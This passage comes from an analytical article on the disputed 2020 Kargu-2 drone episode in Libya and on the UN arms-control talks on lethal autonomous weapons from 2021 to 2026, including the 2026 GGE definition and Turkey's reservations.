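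By then, the objectors had removed the plan for negotiations from the GGE's report. Pecsteen had drafted a report that recommended a political declaration and a new mandate for 2022. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), this mandate would have let the group "negotiate an instrument". Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that in December India, Turkey and the United States argued that the declaration was premature and went beyond what the group had previously agreed. Russia rejected the chair's approach entirely and wanted to renew the existing mandate, which allowed only discussion.

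On 8 December, the last day of its session, the GGE cut the draft's substantive content and made no recommendation about its own future. Stop Killer Robots blamed the United States, Britain, India and Russia for the outcome. Human Rights Watch's *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference* (2021) listed the main blockers as the United States, Israel, India and Russia.

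Human Rights Watch explained in its briefing paper that a treaty within the CCW required agreement at three points: the GGE would recommend a negotiating mandate, the Review Conference would adopt it, and the member states would then negotiate and adopt a protocol. The conference could adopt a mandate without the GGE's recommendation, but it too needed consensus, so any one of the convention's 125 parties could stop the process. By contrast, UN negotiators adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 by a vote of 122 to one. Under the CCW's rule, the single vote against, from the Netherlands, would have blocked it.

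The consensus rule also limited the Libya report's effect. Public alarm might have won over undecided governments, but that would have made no difference unless the objectors also changed their position. India, Russia and the United States maintained that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient. Even a confirmed autonomous attack would not have refuted this, because these states could have replied that the law already applied to it.

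The consensus rule also constrained the objectors, because the GGE's mandate ran out at the end of 2021 and governments needed consensus to renew it. They agreed on a mandate that nobody would veto. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, the group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the convention's existing protocols. Those protocols are binding, so supporters of a treaty could still propose one, but the group had no authority to negotiate it.

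The Review Conference gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2022, half as many as in 2021. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) gives the dates as 7–11 March and 25–29 July. Neil Davison of the ICRC told Reuters that the outcome was "a real missed opportunity". Conboy expected supporters of a new law, such as Austria and New Zealand, to start negotiations outside the UN.

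## Appeals, treaty talks and reference works, 2022 to 2026

After the Review Conference of December 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for much more than the "ambitious plan" he had encouraged there. He did not base his argument on Libya, and the wording of his 2026 appeal implies that he did not consider it established that an autonomous weapon had attacked people there.

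### The appeals of 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, called on world leaders to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They wanted a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot predict. *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, a UN news service story republished by Global Issues, reports that they gave the example of weapons controlled by machine learning, which they called "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This seems to go further than the ICRC's 2021 recommendations, which would have allowed some machine learning if the weapon's users understood it well enough. Given STM's advertising, such a ban would probably have covered the Kargu-2's autonomous mode, whatever happened in Libya.

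The two leaders also acknowledged "increasing reports of testing and use of various types of autonomous weapon systems", but said it was not too late to act. The UN's news story mentions neither the Panel nor Libya, though they may well have had the Panel's report in mind. They described new rules as a preventive measure, and the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line that nobody should cross. The rules could still be preventive even if autonomous weapons were already in use, because an army can use a weapon that finds radars or tanks for itself without crossing that line.

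The General Assembly then asked Guterres to collect governments' views, which he published in July 2024 in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88). The report's chapter on definitions discusses types of weapon rather than particular attacks. Several governments wanted to exclude certain air and missile defences, which armed forces had used for decades without legal controversy. Governments also disagreed over whether "lethal" described what a weapon could do or depended on how people used it.

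The replies that Guterres annexed to the report include none from Turkey or Libya, the two governments best placed to explain what the Kargu-2s had done. The annexes cover only replies that arrived by 25 May 2024, and the UN's disarmament office promised to post later ones online.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, a video message to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, Guterres repeated the 2026 deadline and called for international law to ban machines with the power to take lives without human control. He did not mention Libya, and warned that time was running out for "preventative action". He probably would not have used that phrase if he believed that such a machine had already hunted people down.

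### The "moral red line" of 2026

By March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, expected governments to miss Guterres's deadline, according to ThePrint. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in late August, shortly before the group's final session. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted their warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they defined as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

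The appeal's description of the world as close to crossing a line implies that the world had not yet crossed it. If a Kargu-2 had selected and attacked retreating soldiers in 2020, the world would have crossed the line six years earlier. The description is also hard to reconcile with *New Scientist*'s report, published two months before the appeal, that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a Ukrainian test.

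The plain reading of the sentence fits better with the ICRC's 2021 statement that autonomous weapons were not yet used to target humans directly. On a looser reading, "we" could mean humanity as a whole, and the line could be crossed only when armies generally adopt the practice, so a few early attacks would not count. Guterres and Spoljaric did not define the line that way. Their two organisations had still not confirmed any battlefield use by the time of the appeal, and neither leader claimed to have investigated an attack. The sentence is therefore better evidence that they lacked confirmation than that no such attack had happened.

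In November, the summary line of an article in *The Week*, *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'* (Mathis, 2026), read "Autonomous weapons are 'crossing a moral red line'". The quoted words match the August appeal but omit the qualification "dangerously close to", so they mean that the crossing is under way. Headline writers had treated the Panel's report in much the same way in 2021.

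### Paragraph 25 and the Kargu-2

On 4 September 2026, the GGE adopted by consensus a report on its three years of work, which included a description of LAWS in paragraph 25. The Panel had used the term in 2021 without defining it, and governments could now check that use against the GGE's description.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari writes that the paragraph describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without "intervention by a human being operating the system" and "in a way that results in loss of life".

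Shortly before the group adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch stated for the record how he understood it. The only published text of his remarks is an automatic United Nations transcript, which is unofficial and contains obvious errors. According to the transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". The group had rejected proposals to judge a weapon instead by its design purpose or primary function. This rules out one possible defence of the Kargu-2, that STM meant operators to control it and added autonomy only as an extra.

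If the Kargu-2's software in 2020 could search an area, select a truck or a soldier, and dive at it without anyone's approval, the drone was a LAWS under paragraph 25, even if operators flew every one in Libya by hand. The Panel would then have used the right term, by a standard that governments agreed on five years later. But readers could not tell from the term how the attacks took place, because "the first use of a LAWS in combat" could describe a drone that a soldier steered all the way to its target. The use in Libya probably wouldn't have been the first, either, because the much older Harpy finds radars by itself and can kill their crews.

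If the software could only follow an object the operator had already marked, the Kargu-2 was not a LAWS, and the Panel was wrong to call it one. Such a drone could still have finished an attack after losing contact with its operator, which would explain the Panel's remark about data connectivity but not its use of the word "find".

In an intermediate case, the software could choose targets but had to wait for the operator to press a button, as STM's chief executive said it did. Such a drone was "capable" of attacking alone only if one counts what it could do after a change of settings. In den Bosch did not address this. İsmail Demir's remark that Turkey could field the capability is ambiguous in the same way.

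The first assumption is more likely to be correct. STM advertised an autonomous mode, the Panel described one, and Kallenborn and McDonald both thought the drone had it, although they disagreed about Libya. So paragraph 25 makes the Panel's label easier to defend but much less informative about what happened.

Whether a weapon counts as a LAWS also depends on the operator's instructions. Under an earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon could still be a LAWS if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets, so the Panel's word "programmed" would not have excluded the Kargu-2. In den Bosch explained that the final version distinguishes between a class of targets, from which the weapon selects, and a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. Only the second seems to put a weapon outside the description.

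In Libya, this distinction would separate a crew that spotted one retreating column and launched drones at it from a crew that sent drones along the coast to hit any truck they found. The Panel did not record which happened. The distinction is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paragraph, because it concerns how people plan an attack, while the capability test applies regardless of how they use the weapon. A Kargu-2 that could do both would presumably still count as a LAWS.

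The ICRC (2026) called the description in the July draft "workable and principled" and urged governments not to weaken it. Sari considered the final version a mixed success. He worried mainly that "capable", combined with the loose phrase "operating together", might cover equipment that is not a weapon, such as a sensor that is merely able to contribute to an attack. On that reading, a reconnaissance drone that passed targets to the Kargu-2s might also have been part of a LAWS.

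### Turkey's reservations

Turkey was the only delegation to speak after In den Bosch's explanation. Its representative first said she would not talk about paragraph 25, but later briefly described it as "descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings". Her statement comes from the same automatic transcript. She asked the UN to publish it in writing on the convention's website.

She said that Turkey would join the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations. Turkey read the word "must" in the text as restating duties that states already had. She pointed out that Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Turkey also still held that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

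Two of Turkey's reservations are relevant to weapons like the Kargu-2, although Turkey named neither the drone nor Libya. Turkey understood the text to permit autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and did not accept that human control must be constant or direct in every phase of use. Its examples were self-protection and navigation, which are uncontroversial. But a drone programmed to attack any truck in a given area also works within parameters that a person authorised, so the first reservation could be read to cover what the Panel described.

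The other concerned secrecy. Turkey did not want anyone to read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, a normal concern for an arms exporter. However, paragraph 25 depends on what a weapon can do, and software largely determines what the Kargu-2 can do. If Turkey keeps the code secret and reviews its own weapons, outsiders will have to rely on advertising, denials and wreckage, as they did in 2021.

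Turkey's diplomats had earlier called lethal autonomous weapons hypothetical. Turkey now accepted a description of them and defended some of the things they might do.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE left the next step to the Review Conference in November. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, though it did not reflect all the group's progress. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records a preparatory meeting in September. Austria complained there that a few delegations had forced through deletions at the last minute, but it too wanted to negotiate from the text. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions".

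Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that, halfway through the conference, a large majority of the convention's members wanted binding rules. As in 2021, a majority was not enough because decisions required consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that delegates were still bargaining at two in the morning on Saturday 21 November over a text that would have let them "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

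Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE will continue this work until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The 2021 mandate had been to elaborate "possible measures", so the word "instrument" was a gain for supporters of a treaty.

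Hardly anyone cited Libya as the reason for urgency. In August, Guterres and Spoljaric referred to "advanced technologies employed on the battlefield" and to people suffering in "today's conflicts", without naming a war. In September, Austria spoke of rapid technological change. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that armies were deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". These statements point to current fighting rather than to an offensive six years earlier. Van Rooijen's phrase is also broader than the campaign's 2021 claim, since it would cover software that suggests targets to a human commander.

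A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, the proposal most relevant to the Panel's account, was still in doubt. On 3 December 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* on its law blog, arguing for such a ban. The full title refers to an "urgent need to revisit" the prohibition, which suggests that the idea had lost support in the talks.

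### The Red Cross teaching case

Diplomats mostly did not discuss the Libya case, but teachers of international humanitarian law could use it as a ready-made exercise from the ICRC's online casebook. Petra Rešlová prepared the case as a master's student at Charles University in Prague, supervised by two law professors. According to the disclaimer, "the facts may not always be proven" in some of the texts the casebook reprints.

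Rešlová assembled four documents: the Panel's paragraphs, The Verge's sceptical article, the ICRC's August 2021 statement to the GGE, and part of a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns's report predates the Libyan offensive by seven years and supplies the arguments of principle. He thought robots would struggle to tell whether a soldier was wounded or surrendering. But he also saw a possible advantage in machines, which have no survival instinct and can therefore hold their fire until someone shoots at them. The Panel's paragraph 63, by contrast, describes drones pursuing men as they withdrew.

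In the first sentence of the introduction, Rešlová writes that an autonomous weapon "might have been deployed" in Libya, but then states without qualification that it "targeted fleeing fighters". Two of the discussion questions also treat the use of an autonomous weapon as fact. In one, the Kargu-2 is "the autonomous weapon system used", and the other is about the benefits of using LAWS "in this case". A third is about how the Kargu-2 differs from loitering munitions, though the Panel itself listed it as one.

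Rešlová waits until the seventh of ten groups of questions to ask whether the UN report is clear about the Kargu-2's use in autonomous mode, and whether it claims any casualties from the weapon. The correct answer to both is no. The second question could mislead students, because she refers them to the passage in which The Verge wrongly applied the Panel's remark about casualties to Haftar's men. Both questions are excellent, but they would be more useful at the start, because a class that has already discussed the benefits of autonomous weapons in Libya will have assumed that someone used them autonomously.

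In the last group of questions, Rešlová asks whether only humans should make the decision to kill a particular person and, if so, whether artillery, missiles and bombs meet that standard. This is worth asking whatever happened in Libya. The Tripoli government's howitzers were firing in the same campaign, and their crews presumably did not pick out each person they hit. Anyone who objects to the Kargu-2 on this ground has to explain why a shell is different. Heyns would answer that a person decided to use lethal force and bears responsibility for it, but one could say the same of a soldier who launches a drone.

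### How other works describe the episode

Reference works can present the autonomous attack as possible, as something the Panel reported, or as established. Rešlová presents it as possible in her introduction but as established in several of her questions.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving artificial intelligence, reproduces a news story that rightly treats the attack as only a possibility, saying that it "may or may not represent the first battlefield killing by an autonomous drone". The story also includes Ulrike Franke's doubts about casualties and Jack McDonald's about the drone's mode. Still, a casual reader may assume from its inclusion in a catalogue of incidents that something definite happened.

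Hitoshi Nasu's article for the Lieber Institute also starts by treating the use of LAWS as only possible. Nasu later refers to "the deployment of the Kargu-2 in Libya" and says the Panel noted the drone's effectiveness in hunting down retreating forces, although the Panel had credited armed drones and autonomous weapons together. Nasu then argues that software might detect a surrender when a soldier throws away a weapon, but could miss someone who is unconscious or unable to let go of it. That would be a problem for any drone of this type, whether or not one attacked by itself in 2020, so this part of the legal discussion does not need the stronger wording.

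The UNIDIR commentary is the clearest example of the middle group. It opens with the statement that the age of autonomous warfare has arrived, then immediately adds "Or so it would seem". It goes on to attribute to the UN report the claim that the Tripoli government's forces used Kargu-2s to strike a retreating column. The attribution is proper, but the Panel did not describe a strike on one column. The singular "UAV Strike" in the commentary's title also makes the episode seem like a single, definite event, which it is not in the Panel's account.

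Unlike the *Washington Post* in July 2021, none of these works consistently presents an autonomous attack as established. But they all depend on the same few sentences by the Panel, so their agreement that something notable may have happened is not independent evidence that it did.
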